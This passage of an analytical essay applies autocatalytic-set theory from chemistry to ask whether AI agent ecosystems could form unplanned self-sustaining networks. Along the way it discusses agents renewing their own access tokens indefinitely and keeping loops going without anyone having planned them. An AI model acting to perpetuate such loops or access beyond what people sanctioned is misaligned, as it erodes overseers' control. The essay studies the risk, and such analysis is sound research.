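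Finally, agents choose their steps, whereas molecules react when they happen to meet. An agent may ignore a useful script or invent a step that nobody had listed, so a list of steps drawn up in advance will be incomplete. Compiling the list afterwards from records of what agents did is easier to get right, but it leaves out steps that they could have taken and didn't.

### Firms and goods

John Padgett and Woody Powell's book *The Emergence of Organizations and Markets* (2012) uses ideas from chemistry to explain how new kinds of organization arise. Its thesis, as Padgett summarized it in the Institute for Advanced Study's *History, Evolution, and Social Networks*, is that actors create relations in the short run, but "in the long run, relations make actors". This idea fits AI agents well, because much of what an agent does in a role depends on the instructions and files it receives.

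Padgett, McMahan and Zhong (2009) simulated this idea in *Economic Production as Chemistry II*. Skills correspond to reactions, products correspond to chemicals, and firms hold the skills. At the start, 200 skills are scattered at random among 100 firms on a grid. Each skill turns one product into another. When a firm passes a product to a neighbour that can transform it further, one of the two skills involved gains a copy, and a skill chosen at random from the whole population disappears. A firm that loses all its skills dies. Firms survive in the long run only if they belong to a chain of skills that closes into a loop.

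Nobody in the simulation plans anything, and firms don't choose their inputs. In an earlier version, Padgett and colleagues compared firms that drew inputs at random with firms that picked exactly the input they needed. Picking made the system settle down faster but did not change where it ended up. So a limited degree of choice doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison with chemistry. But AI agents can also refuse a task, reorganize the work or decide to keep a loop going, and the simulation covers none of this.

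Who could trade with whom mattered more. Loops of up to four skills survived when any skill could pass products to any other, but loops of five or more always collapsed. When firms traded only with their neighbours, some longer loops also survived. Large loops may therefore be less likely to survive in ecosystems where every agent can reach every other. This inference is weak because the model is a type of hypercycle, a system in which self-copying members help one another, and the members of a RAF need not copy themselves.

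At about the time the book appeared, Hordijk and colleagues ended a 2012 paper on the structure of autocatalytic sets by suggesting that a generalized RAF theory might apply to ecology and economics. MIT Technology Review's *The single theory that could explain emergence* (2012) reported their reasoning that an economy turns raw materials into products such as hammers and spades, which then help to transform more raw materials.

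Hordijk and Kauffman tested the idea ten years later in the simulation described above. It starts with ten goods and combines up to four existing goods at a time to make new ones, until there are at least 1,000. It randomly assigns which goods help to produce which others. When each good helped to produce five or six others on average, about half the runs contained a RAF, which usually included most of the economy.

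Hordijk and Kauffman conclude that their results strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set. That seems too strong, because the simulation shows that an economy with randomly assigned catalysts can contain a RAF, but real tools are not assigned to uses at random, and the study didn't examine a real economy. *Technology networks* (2017) comes closer to examining one by looking for autocatalytic structure in patent databases. It describes itself as a first step, and it tracks how the network of technologies changes but doesn't model why.

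### Minds and language models

Gabora and Steel apply the theory to cognition. The items are mental representations, such as memories and ideas, and a reaction is a change in one of them through learning or reflection. The food set consists of innate knowledge and outside stimuli. They suggest that only outside stimuli could act as catalysts in the minds of early human ancestors, and that later one thought could trigger another, which made long streams of thought possible. An agent that acts only when a person prompts it differs in a similar way from a network in which one agent's output triggers another agent's work.

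Gabora and Steel prove that their model of the mind always contains a RAF, namely the set of all the mental reactions that have actually happened. But this follows almost directly from the model's setup, because any reaction that happened must already have had its reactant and its trigger. Anyone who studies agents' activity logs risks finding a RAF for the same reason. If they list only completed steps, and count whatever helpful thing was present each time as the catalyst, the log will always contain one.

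Two publications from 2024 seem to disagree about whether language models are autocatalytic. Zhang and colleagues observe that "LLMs can use their outputs as catalysts". A model can write notes or work through a problem in steps, and feeding that text back in improves its later answers. Most image-recognition systems can't do this because they can't take the labels they produce as input. Gabora and Bach (2024), in *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, conclude that "current AIs are not autocatalytic". Their reasons are that AI systems don't come into existence through interactions among their own parts, don't repair the hardware they run on, and act only when prompted.

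Both claims can be true. Zhang and colleagues ask whether one output can help to produce another, while Gabora and Bach ask whether a whole system makes and maintains itself. Gabora and Bach's standard is stricter, and closer to autopoiesis than to the definition of a RAF. A RAF of agents would not have to repair its hardware if the surroundings supplied computing time, just as *E. coli* doesn't have to make its own sugar. Neither publication examines a large group of agents that share files for months. Gabora and Bach add that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used the theory to analyse artificial networks, and that perhaps nobody should.

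Gabora has since taken a more qualified position. In *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (2026), Vieira and Gabora argued that AI systems do show autocatalytic organization, but only in a limited form tied to particular tasks. On their view, a prompt provides both food and catalysts, and a temporary RAF forms among the model's internal representations, then dissolves when the prompt changes.

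The evidence for this is thin. One experiment used a random network of 20 items and 50 reactions. Another trained a tiny language model and found that its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on different parts of a text, became more focused. Vieira and Gabora take this as a sign that a RAF was forming, but they did not run the RAF algorithm on the model, and they leave adapting such algorithms to future work. They also classify the "query", which determines what the model attends to, as a catalyst. Attention can't operate without a query, so by the usual test the query is an input rather than a catalyst.

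Their proof that large RAFs appear only above a certain level of catalysis also has a problem, because it assumes that catalysed steps alone can build any RAF from food. This is true of CAFs but not of other RAFs, such as the loop of r1, r2 and r3.

Vieira and Gabora call the organization temporary because the structures they describe disappear with the prompt. Even if they are right about what happens inside a single model, that reason doesn't apply to an agent ecosystem, where a script or an index that one agent saves to a shared folder remains available to the next agent.

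## How much mutual support is needed before a self-sustaining set appears

The RAF algorithm can check whether a particular network contains an autocatalytic set. Premise 2 of the argument for an unintended organization is the broader claim that such a set is likely to exist once enough of the things that agents make also help make others. Mathematicians have worked out how much is enough for networks in which catalysts are assigned at random. In these networks, the likelihood of an autocatalytic set depends mainly on the catalysis level, which is the average number of transformations that one item catalyses, and on the number of ways to make each item.

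### The binary polymer model

Most of the results concern Kauffman's binary polymer model. Its molecules are all the strings of 0s and 1s up to a maximum length n. Its reactions join two strings end to end or split one string into two, and a join and the matching split usually count as one reversible reaction in simulations. The food set is usually the same as in the five-reaction example that illustrated the algorithm, but when n is 10, the full model has 2,046 molecules and 16,388 reactions.

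Only the catalysis is random. In the basic version, each molecule has the same small probability p of catalysing any given reaction, so the catalysis level f equals p times the number of reactions. Researchers generate many networks with the same f, run the algorithm on each, and count how many contain a RAF.

Steel and colleagues generated 1,000 networks with n = 10 at each of several catalysis levels. They found no RAFs below a level of about 1.2, and just above it 6 of the 1,000 networks had one. In simulations reported in *Autocatalytic Sets in Polymer Networks with Variable Catalysis Distributions* (Hordijk and Steel, 2016), half the networks had a RAF at a level of about 1.3 and nearly all did at 2. RAFs therefore go from very rare to present in nearly every network with less than one extra catalysed reaction per molecule.

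The first RAFs to appear are large. In those six networks they averaged 1,222 reactions, and the irreducible RAFs inside them averaged 624. Steel and colleagues proved that small RAFs are very unlikely at the threshold and that the size of the smallest grows exponentially with n. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* compares the change to how a giant cluster suddenly appears in a random network. As catalysed reactions become more common, isolated ones link into pairs and then into small groups, until a few more reactions join many of the groups. The comparison is loose because 1,222 reactions are only about 7% of the network.

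Longer strings hardly raise the required level. Hordijk and colleagues estimate that it stays between one and two reactions per molecule for n up to at least 50. A system with n = 50 has more than two quadrillion kinds of molecule, so the estimate for that size must be extrapolated from smaller simulations, in which the required level rose by just under 0.02 for each extra digit of length.

Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, proved that growth in f, the average number of reactions each molecule catalyses, in proportion to the maximum molecule length n is both necessary and sufficient. The probability of a self-sustaining set (a RAF) falls towards zero if f grows more slowly than n and rises towards one if f grows faster. This largely answers Lifson's objection that Kauffman had let each molecule catalyse too many reactions. Kauffman's original argument fixed the probability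 that a molecule catalyses a given reaction while the number of reactions grew exponentially, so each molecule had to catalyse exponentially many of them.

The modest requirement applies only if reactions can sometimes happen without their catalysts. For a CAF, in which every catalyst must be present before its reaction first runs, Mossel and Steel proved that f has to grow exponentially with n. When n is 20, each molecule could catalyse more than 8,000 reactions and their bound would still put the chance of a CAF at 10% or less. For RAFs of that length, the simulated trend suggests that about 1.5 reactions per molecule would be enough. If agents are anything like this model, a self-sustaining set is far more likely to exist when agents can occasionally do a job slowly, without the tool that normally helps.

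### Where the threshold comes from

The linear rule follows from the chance that a reaction has no catalyst at all. Any given molecule catalyses a particular reaction with probability f/|R|, where |R| is the number of reactions. All |X| molecules fail to catalyse it with probability

(1 − f/|R|)^|X| ≈ exp(−f|X|/|R|).

The quantity f|X|/|R| is the average number of catalysts per reaction. There are f|X| catalysis pairs in total, and the reactions share them out.

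In the polymer model, there are roughly n times as many reactions as molecules, where n is the maximum string length. A string of length L can be cut at L − 1 places, so there are L − 1 ways to make it by joining two shorter strings. About half of all strings have length n, and most of the rest are nearly as long. If each molecule catalyzes f reactions on average, each reaction has about f/n catalysts on average. When n doubles, f must also double to keep that average the same.

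Linear growth is necessary because every RAF needs at least one reaction whose inputs are all food, and the number of such reactions doesn't depend on n. If f/n shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that any of them has a catalyst, and therefore the chance that a RAF forms.

To see why it is sufficient, let q be the chance that a reaction has no catalyst. A string of length s + 1 can be made from shorter strings in s ways, and the probability that none of them has a catalyst is q^s. There are 2^(s+1) strings of that length, so the expected number of them that no catalysed reaction can make from shorter strings is 2(2q)^s. When q is below one half, this number shrinks as strings get longer, because longer strings can be made in more ways. Mossel and Steel's bound gives a probability above 99% that a self-sustaining set appears when f is 4n, for any n above 2.

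At n = 10 that would be a level of 40, about thirty times what the simulations needed. Hordijk and Steel explain most of the gap by the proof's stricter requirements, since its RAF must make every string in the system and use only joins. When they imposed the same requirements in simulations, the level needed rose by 1.51 for each extra digit, close to the theoretical 1.63. The 0.02 trend applies when any RAF is accepted.

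According to the formula, about 85% of reactions have no catalyst at n = 10 and f = 1.3, yet half the networks contain a RAF. The other 15% are often enough because a molecule that can't be made by one route can often be made by another. Extra routes lower the share of reactions that have a catalyst, but they also add ways to make each molecule.

### If every product has only one route

An agent network might have far fewer alternative ways to make each artifact. Suppose each artifact comes from exactly one step and each step makes one artifact, so that |X| = |R|. The chance that a step has no catalyst is then exp(−f).

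| Catalysis level f | Chance that a step has no catalyst | Chance that 10 given steps all have one | Chance that 100 given steps all have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 99% | 91% |

The last two columns require only that a catalyst exist somewhere in the network. A RAF must meet a stricter condition, because it must also be able to make its catalysts or receive them as food. Even under the looser condition, at a level of 3, a product that takes 100 steps would almost always have at least one step without a catalyst.

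Short production chains need much less mutual support. *The Expected Number of Viable Autocatalytic Sets in Chemical Reaction Systems* (Kauffman and Steel, 2020) studies networks in which each reaction makes its own distinct product directly from food and no food item is a catalyst. In these networks, a RAF exists exactly when catalysis runs in a loop or an item helps to make itself. For f below 1, the probability of a RAF lies between 1 − exp(−f) and −ln(1 − f), however many reactions there are. At f = 0.5, this is between 39% and 69%. If agents make most things directly from outside supplies, it could therefore be enough for each artifact to catalyse half a step on average.

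The bound comes from *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2019), which examines how many kinds of item a RAF requires when the probability of catalysis is fixed. If any given artifact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping with any given step, a one-route network has a catalysis level of 0.5 at 500 steps and 7 at 7,000 steps. On this reasoning, increasing variety alone eventually produces a RAF.

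This may not hold for agents if the probability falls as their network grows, which could happen if later tools serve narrower purposes than earlier ones. If the probability halves each time the number of steps doubles, the catalysis level never rises.

### When a few items do most of the helping

In real chemistry, catalysis is rarely spread evenly across molecules. Hordijk and Steel compared the basic model with several uneven versions. In the most extreme, called "all-or-nothing", each molecule catalyses either every reaction or none. They proved that the linear rule holds for all these versions, but the transition looks very different.

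For n = 10 and an average level of 1, about 12% of all-or-nothing networks contain a RAF, whereas Steel and colleagues found none at that level under even catalysis. At a level of 2, the share is only about 22%, compared with nearly all networks under even catalysis. An all-or-nothing network has a RAF exactly when it happens to contain a universal catalyst, so the average level is a poor predictor of whether any one network has a RAF.

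Uneven catalysis also allows small RAFs, because the short chain of reactions that makes a universal catalyst from food is enough to form one. Kauffman and Steel proved that, for a given average level of catalysis, spreading catalysis evenly produces the smallest expected number of RAFs. In their one-route networks, every group of reactions that includes the one making a universal catalyst is a RAF. A network of twenty reactions could therefore contain more than 500,000 RAFs, all dependent on the same catalyst.

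Small simulations can be misleading. Hordijk and colleagues first simulated molecules that catalyse very unequal numbers of reactions, following a power law, and the required level of catalysis didn't seem to rise with n. The rise became visible only when Hordijk and Steel extended the simulations to n = 20.

Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, take unevenness further. In their model, published in November, molecule x catalyses reaction r with probability

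1 − exp(−λ W(x) K(x, r)).

Here λ is the overall intensity of catalysis, W(x) is a random weight for how active molecule x is, and K(x, r) measures how well x suits reaction r. The chance that a reaction has no catalyst is exp(−λM), where M is the sum of W(x)K(x, r) over all molecules. If λM tends to zero for every reaction that needs only food, the probability of a RAF tends to zero. If the smallest λM among the joining reactions grows without limit, the probability of a RAF tends to one.

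Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how unequal the weights are. Kim and Sönmez draw them from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a weight exceeds w is w^(−α). When α is above 1 (the finite-mean regime), the average weight approaches a fixed value as the number of molecules grows. The outcome then depends on the intensity λ much as it does when all weights are equal, and RAFs disappear as λ tends to zero. When α is 1 or less (the infinite-mean regime), the average never settles, because larger samples keep including weights big enough to raise it.

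RAFs can then appear with probability tending to one even as λ tends to zero. If α is below 1 and every molecule suits every reaction equally well, whether RAFs appear depends on λ^α N^(1−α), where N is the number of molecules. This quantity can grow even as λ shrinks.

With α = 1/2, a million molecules and λ = 0.001, a molecule of median weight would catalyse about 0.07 reactions on average, so most such molecules would catalyse none. But the largest weight would typically be around a trillion, and the molecule with that weight would almost certainly catalyse any given reaction. Kim and Sönmez prove that, under a slightly stronger condition on λ, the probability that a single molecule catalyses every reaction in some RAF tends to one.

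The linear rule still holds, because a small λ doesn't mean a small average level of catalysis. In the example, each molecule catalyzes around 1,000 reactions on average, but a few exceptional molecules account for nearly all of that catalysis. The result therefore shows that a RAF can exist when almost every molecule in the network is useless as a catalyst, but it doesn't show that catalysis can be scarce overall.

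This matters for agent ecosystems because a few general-purpose models and tools help with nearly everything. If the usefulness of tools is as unequal as in the infinite-mean regime, studying typical tools would tell us little about whether a RAF exists.

In the theorem, the food set is a handful of molecules out of a vast number, so the network almost certainly makes the strongest catalyst itself. Among agents, by contrast, outside companies supply the models and many of the most general tools, and counting those as catalysts makes the test trivial. The theorem is more relevant to general-purpose artifacts that agents maintain themselves, such as a shared library of scripts or a program that starts new agents and gives them tasks. One such artifact could complete a self-sustaining set among steps that otherwise do little to support one another.

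### From random strings to designed networks

The theorems assume random wiring, unlimited food and, in most cases, networks that grow without limit. Agent networks are finite, but the assumption of limitless growth matters least because Mossel and Steel's 99% bound and the bound for one-route networks both hold at finite sizes. The assumption of unlimited food affects whether a set survives more than whether it exists.

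The comparison is weakest in its assumption of random wiring, because people choose which tools agents have, and permissions determine which agents can use them. Hordijk and colleagues tested one kind of restriction in the polymer model, letting a molecule catalyse a reaction only if it contained a short sequence matching the place where the strings join. At n = 10 this ruled out about three quarters of the possible pairs of molecules and reactions. The linear rule still held, but each remaining pair had to be about four times as likely to work. Permissions might have a similar effect if they were scattered evenly across a network.

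Permissions usually fall in particular places, however, and Kim and Sönmez show that this can matter more than the average. They construct two networks in which the average misleads:

- In one network, almost nothing catalyses anything, but one reaction makes its own catalyst directly from food. A RAF is almost certain.
- In the other, every molecule catalyses a huge number of reactions, but none of those that start from food. A RAF is impossible.

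A company would resemble the second network if its agents could use any tool on existing projects but had no tools, scripts or instructions for handling material from outside. Adding a single tool for incoming material would barely change the average, but it could make a RAF possible.

Design can also make catalysis more efficient, because a planner can give each step the one tool it needs. When catalysts are assigned at random, some reactions get several and others get none. In the customer-support example, the index, script and tests form a working loop even though each catalyses only one step. But people mostly design tools to serve customers, and such tools may do little to help make other tools. We can't tell from theory alone which tendency is stronger.

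### Measurements of agents and their tools

Applying the formula to agents requires knowing how many tools make a typical task far easier, how many different routes lead to a typical artifact, and which of the tools agents make themselves. Published measurements cover parts of this, mostly for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that offers such tools is called an MCP server.

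The supply of tools is large. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, or about nine per server. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) extracts 1,328,233 tool specifications from source code across 17 marketplaces and examines how far the tools duplicate one another. But duplicates don't add new routes to a product. Ten interchangeable search tools only give the same step ten possible catalysts.

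Tools for information technology account for 90% of the downloads that *How are AI agents used?* tracks. These tools could plausibly support one another, because agents can use software tools to build others. But downloads show only that someone obtained a tool, and most may come from developers trying things out.

*ParaAgent* (2026) comes closer to measuring a network. It maps dependencies among 50,011 tools, using language models to judge whether one tool needs or should follow another. The map has 147,503 links, but 16,991 of the tools are unconnected. In 43,087 of the links, or 0.86 per tool, one tool requires a value or state that another produces, so these links describe inputs rather than catalysts.

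The other 104,416 links, about two per tool, mark an optional order. The figure of two per tool shouldn't be compared with the threshold of one to two in the polymer model, because running one tool before another doesn't necessarily make the second work better. Using a tool also doesn't normally produce another tool, so a loop in this map would not show that the tools help to make one another.

*MCP-Eco* (2026) links software projects to the servers they are set up to use. It identifies 5,138 distinct pairings among 78,302 candidate server projects and 16,165 candidate user projects. That is about 0.07 known user projects per server, far below one. The true number is probably much higher, because more than a third of the 9,200 recorded configurations could not be matched to a server and private projects are missing. The data could still help researchers find loops if they checked which user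 projects are also servers. However, a pairing shows only that a project can call a tool, so the data would not establish whether the tool speeds up the project's work.

None of these measurements gives the catalysis level. To estimate it, researchers could pair artifacts with steps at random and have agents attempt each step with and without its paired artifact. In a network with 1,000 steps and a catalysis level of 1, the artifact would greatly help in about one pair in 1,000, so researchers would find roughly ten such pairs by testing 10,000.

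If help is as concentrated as in Kim and Sönmez's infinite-mean regime, even that many random trials could miss the few artifacts that matter most. It would be better to start with the most widely used artifacts that agents maintain themselves and test each on many steps, including those that begin from outside supplies.

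## Why an autocatalytic set may still die out

A complete list of which artifacts help with which steps could show that a RAF exists among a group of agents, but not that it would last. The RAF definition covers only which steps are possible and what each one needs. Survival also depends on how fast the network makes and loses each item. A RAF could be sustained at suitable rates, but the actual rates may be unsuitable. Ravoni (2020), in *Long-term behaviours of Autocatalytic Sets*, notes that the RAF conditions don't tightly constrain how a system behaves over time.

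### Production against breakdown

Hordijk and Steel simulated four reactions, each of which joins two food molecules into a longer one. Two of the reactions make each other's catalysts and so form a RAF. The other two have no catalysts, and all four compete for the same food. Hordijk and Steel gave all four the same basic rate, so that any advantage the RAF had would come only from its feedback.

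When the long molecules never broke down, the products of the uncatalysed pair grew linearly and those of the RAF grew exponentially. When the molecules could split again, all the amounts levelled off, but the RAF's products stayed far more plentiful than the uncatalysed pair's. As Hordijk and Steel lowered the rate of joining relative to the rate of splitting, the RAF's advantage shrank and finally disappeared, although its structure had not changed.

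A second simulation followed a RAF of eight reactions, each of which ran 20 times more slowly without its catalyst. Parts of the RAF stayed inactive until a chance uncatalysed reaction supplied a missing catalyst. One molecule became scarcer when a later part of the RAF started up and used it as an input, so the growth of one part can reduce another.

The structure of an autocatalytic set is enough to predict whether it will survive only in special cases. Ravoni draws on a theorem about networks in which every reaction can be reversed, directly or through other reactions, and which meet a technical condition called deficiency zero. For any starting amounts and reaction rates, such a network has exactly one steady state with every item present. Agent networks will rarely qualify, because most of their work can't be reversed. For example, deleting a report doesn't recover the computing time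 used to produce it.

### A ring of three artifacts

The effect of rates is easiest to see in a small model. In the customer-support example, the document index helps agents make the test suite, the test suite helps them make the search script, and the script helps them make the index. Suppose many teams keep such artifacts, and let A, B and C be the numbers of indexes, test suites and scripts in working order. Agents renew each kind at a rate k times the stock of the kind before it, and each kind disappears at a rate d times its own stock:

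- change in A per day = k₁C − d₁A
- change in B per day = k₂A − d₂B
- change in C per day = k₃B − d₃C

An index lasts 1/d₁ days on average and leads to k₂ new test suites a day, so it leads to k₂/d₁ test suites over its lifetime. Each test suite leads to k₃/d₂ scripts, and each script to k₁/d₃ indexes. Going once around the ring, one index therefore leads to

(k₁ × k₂ × k₃) / (d₁ × d₂ × d₃)

new indexes. If this number is above 1, the ring grows, and if it is below 1, the ring dies out. The condition for survival is that the product of the k's exceeds the product of the d's.

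The equations give the same result. If all three stocks grow at a common daily rate λ, then (λ + d₁)(λ + d₂)(λ + d₃) = k₁k₂k₃. The left side equals d₁d₂d₃ when λ is zero and rises with λ, so λ can be positive only if k₁k₂k₃ is larger than d₁d₂d₃.

| Rates per day | Product of k's | Product of d's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every k = 0.5, every d = 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.064 | Grows, doubling about every 7 days |
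| The same, but one d = 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.112 | Grows, doubling about every 40 days |
| The same, but one d = 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.144 | Dies out, halving about every 31 days |

In the second row, one kind of artifact leads to only 0.71 successors per copy, but the ring still grows because the other two kinds lead to 1.25 each. The rate for one kind is therefore not enough to tell whether the ring will last. In the third row, the ring takes a month to lose half its stock, so it could look healthy for weeks after it began to fail.

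Files can be lost by going stale as well as by being deleted. If the pages the indexes cover start to change twice as often, indexes may be lost about twice as fast, even if no one touches the files. Stale files are thus the closest counterpart among agents to molecules that break down.

A ring with favourable rates can also die out by bad luck while it is small. Suppose copies appear and disappear independently at random, at the rates in the first row of the table. A ring that starts with one copy of each artifact then has a 51% chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten copies of each has about a 1 in 800 chance.

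*Stability conditions of chemical networks in a linear framework* (2025) shows that a wider family of self-amplifying networks, including larger ones, can also grow only if the loss rate stays below a finite threshold.

The autocatalysis threshold is the highest loss rate at which a network can still grow. According to *General multi-scale estimates for Lyapunov data of Perron-Frobenius matrices* (2025), the standard stoichiometric definition of autocatalysis does not include loss rates, so a network can meet that definition even when its loss rate is above the threshold.

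### Limited food and flooded channels

The ring model's main omission is the limit on food, or raw materials. Jain and Krishna's *Large extinctions in an evolutionary model* derives equations of the same form as the ring model's from chemistry by assuming that raw materials are plentiful and fixed, and that uncatalysed production is negligible. We can't safely make either assumption about AI agents.

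As a ring of artifacts grows, more copies share the same computing budget, and the k's fall. With every d at 0.4, the ring would grow until every k had fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, then stay at whatever size the budget supports. If another group of agents drew on the same budget and pushed the k's below 0.4, the ring would shrink.

Leaving out uncatalysed production, by contrast, may make the ring look more fragile than it is. If agents can sometimes rebuild an index without the script, a few indexes will keep appearing after the scripts have gone, and the ring may restart.

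Agents' attention is also limited, since a model can take in only so much text at once. If unhelpful messages fill a shared channel, agents find fewer of the useful artifacts, and every k falls even though the artifacts still exist.

In chemistry, Filisetti, Villani and colleagues (2014) suggest in *On RAF sets and autocatalytic cycles in random reaction networks* that molecules that pile up without serving as inputs or catalysts are a major obstacle to the appearance of RAFs. They also found many networks that had loops of catalysts but no RAF, because the networks couldn't make the loops' inputs from food. These results concern whether a RAF exists in the first place, so they only loosely support the comparison with flooded channels.

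### Organizations that cannot start from food alone

Chemical organization theory offers another way to identify sets that might last. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio, in *Chemical organization theory*, define an organization as a set of items with two properties:

- **Closed:** reactions among the members make nothing outside the set.
- **Self-maintaining:** all the reactions that the members make possible can run at positive rates without any member's stock falling.

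This sense of the word has nothing to do with roles or succession, so "chemical organization" is a clearer name for it here.

A set may fail to maintain itself even if some reaction makes each of its members. Suppose item a can turn into b, b can turn back into a, and both decay. Each reaction uses up one item to make the other, so the total can only fall, and both eventually vanish. Similarly, if two agents keep converting a single file between two formats, neither can restore it once someone deletes it.

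Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio proved that whenever a system of this kind reaches a steady state, the items present form a chemical organization. The converse is false, as *Synergy and Complementarity* (2026) also notes. The three-artifact ring dies out when one loss rate is 0.9, yet it is still a chemical organization, because the definition requires only that production could keep up with losses at some set of rates, not necessarily the actual ones.

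Steel and colleagues showed that if the inputs to a set of reactions all trace back to food, everything those reactions can build from food forms a chemical organization. This is because the early reactions can run fast enough to keep the later ones supplied.

Some chemical organizations, however, can't be built from food alone. In an example from Steel and colleagues, three reactions form a ring in which they need one another's products as inputs. When the reactions run at equal rates, they make each of these products exactly as fast as they use it, leaving no surplus to replace losses. If any of these products also decay, their total falls and the ring stops.

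Access credentials could put a group of agents in the same situation. Suppose the agents must present their current access token to a server to get the next one. They can't make the first token from computing time, web pages or tasks, so a person has to issue it. After that, they can renew their access indefinitely. But if the token expires during an outage, they lose access permanently, even if they still have all their files and budget. They would have some margin only if they could use one token to get two.

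A group like this needs a founding event, which makes it less likely to arise by accident than a group that can start from its ordinary supplies. The event may be small, such as an employee issuing a token for one afternoon's work. It must come from outside the group, because a chemical organization is closed and can't produce a new kind of item. It may come from another network. Steel and colleagues define a co-RAF as a set of reactions that may be unable to form a RAF alone but forms one together with a separate RAF, which can supply a missing input or catalyst.

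*A Structural Theory of Admissible Transitions in Biological Reaction Networks* (2026) concludes that the organization a system ends up with may depend on the path it takes. Two companies with identical agents and tools could therefore develop different lasting networks, or none, depending on what people happened to contribute and when.

### Why one inhibitor can outweigh many catalysts

In Kauffman and Steel's model, a reaction needs only one catalyst, but a single inhibitor blocks it, however many catalysts it has.

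Larger sets are more likely to contain an item that blocks one of the set's own steps, because they have more pairs of items and steps. Suppose each item has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking any given step. A set of 20 items and 20 steps has 400 pairs, and the chance that no item blocks a step is 67%. A set of 100 items and 100 steps has 10,000 pairs, and that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

Adding catalysts helps only up to a point. Kauffman and Steel proved that when catalysis is spread evenly across reactions, doubling it offsets a limited amount of inhibition, so that the expected number of working RAFs doesn't fall. By their formula, doubling from an average of one catalyst per reaction offsets up to about 0.31 inhibitors per reaction. Doubling from three offsets only about 0.05, because most reactions already have a catalyst and gain nothing from another.

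Inhibition does less damage when it is concentrated. Kauffman and Steel found that, for a given average amount of inhibition, the expected number of working RAFs is highest when a few items block everything and the rest block nothing, because many sets can exclude the harmful items. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* shows that RAFs remain likely in many networks when inhibition is low.

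Among agents, conflicting edits are the natural counterpart to inhibition. One group might reformat a shared configuration file to suit its own tools and break another group's tests. Each group's tools would work on their own but not alongside the other's. Likewise, Hordijk and Steel point out that combining two uninhibited RAFs may not give an uninhibited RAF, so a network can have several largest uninhibited RAFs instead of a single maxRAF.

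Most conflicts between agents probably slow work down without stopping it, but a slowdown can be enough to make a set die out. In the growing version of the three-artifact ring, halving one of the k's reduces their product to 0.0625, slightly below the 0.064 needed to sustain the ring. The ring would then die out, though it would take about seven months to lose half its stock.

### Growth followed by a crash

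A set that has grown for a long time can still collapse suddenly. In *Crashes, Recoveries, and 'Core-shifts' in a Model of Evolving Networks*, Jain and Krishna simulated a pond with 100 kinds of molecule, each with a 1 in 400 chance of catalysing the production of any other. Each time the amounts settled, the simulation replaced one of the scarcest kinds with a new kind that had random links. They repeated this for a total of 1.55 million steps.

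In this model, a set is autocatalytic if each member has a catalyst within the set. This definition is looser than the RAF one because it ignores inputs. At these settings, a small autocatalytic set takes about 1,600 steps on average to appear. Its members then become more plentiful than the molecules outside it, so the simulation removes outsiders, and newcomers that a member catalyzes join the set. In one run, the first set was a pair of molecules that appeared at step 2,854. By step 3,880, the set included all 100 kinds of molecule.

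Once a set includes every molecule, the next one to disappear has to be a member. The damage depends on whether that member is in the core or the periphery. The core consists of the loops that sustain everything else in the set, while the periphery depends on the core but doesn't help sustain it. A core can survive the loss of a member if it has several overlapping loops, but not if it has only one.

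Jain and Krishna counted 701 crashes in their simulation, where a crash meant that more than half of the kinds died out in a single step. In 136 of these crashes, the autocatalytic set's core was a single loop, and the simulation removed a member of that loop. This left no autocatalytic set, and an average of 98 of the 100 kinds died out.

In another 476 crashes, a different loop took over as the core, and whatever had depended only on the old core died out. About half of these takeovers followed the arrival of a new molecule that completed a rival loop. In the rest, the rival loop already existed in the periphery and took over when the old core lost an important member. One such loss reduced the number of surviving kinds of molecule from 100 to 3.

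The molecules whose removal caused these crashes had 2.25 links on average, compared with 2.27 for all molecules. Counting links would not have identified them, because their importance came from their position in a small core.

An expired credential could have the same effect among agents. Suppose a script uses a credential to refresh an index, agents rely on the index to maintain the script, and hundreds of other tools rely on the index too. If the credential expires, the index goes stale, the script falls out of date, and the other tools gradually stop working, so the number of tools is a poor measure of how robust the network is.

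The comparison between molecules and agents has limits. The model tracks each molecule's share of the total, so it shows which molecules displace others but not whether the total in the pond is falling. It also removes only the scarcest kinds, which is more like automatically deleting rarely used files than like a credential expiring. Unlike molecules, an agent might notice a missing part and replace it, for example by asking for a new credential.

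Agent networks may also recover differently from the model. After a complete crash in the model, a new autocatalytic set must appear by chance, which again takes about 1,600 steps on average. If some set survives, regrowth begins at once, on a timescale of about 400 steps. When a network of agents stops because a credential expired, its scripts and notes remain on disk. If someone renews the credential before those files become useless, the network could resume without forming again.

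## What artificial chemistry simulations show about unplanned self-maintenance

An artificial chemistry is a simulation in which researchers fill a mixture with symbols or short programs, which meet at random and transform one another by fixed rules. The products stay in the mixture and take part in later meetings, so the network of reactions grows out of the items themselves. RAF theory, by contrast, starts from a list of items, reactions and catalysts that someone has already drawn up. Most artificial chemistries also limit the size of the mixture by removing or overwriting old items as new ones appear, so a kind of item doesn't last long unless something keeps making it.

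Artificial chemistry simulations can show whether self-maintaining sets of molecules form when nobody has chosen their members. Often the simulations instead produce a self-replicator, a molecule that copies itself and crowds out everything else. Experiments that yield only self-replicators are weaker evidence about unplanned organizations of AI agents, because the members of such an organization would more likely make one another than copy themselves.

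### Expressions that make one another

The simulation closest to the question is AlChemy, short for "algorithmic chemistry". Fontana and Buss (1994), in *The Arrival of the Fittest*, used expressions of the lambda calculus as its molecules. The lambda calculus is a formal language in which an expression can be a function that takes other expressions as input. When expression A meets expression B, the computer applies A to B and simplifies the result to a new expression, C:

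A + B → A + B + C

A standard run begins with 1,000 different random expressions. A meeting between two expressions, A and B, uses up neither. If the calculation hasn't finished after 10,000 steps, the meeting produces nothing. Each productive meeting adds one expression and removes another at random, so an expression lasts about 1,000 productive meetings on average.

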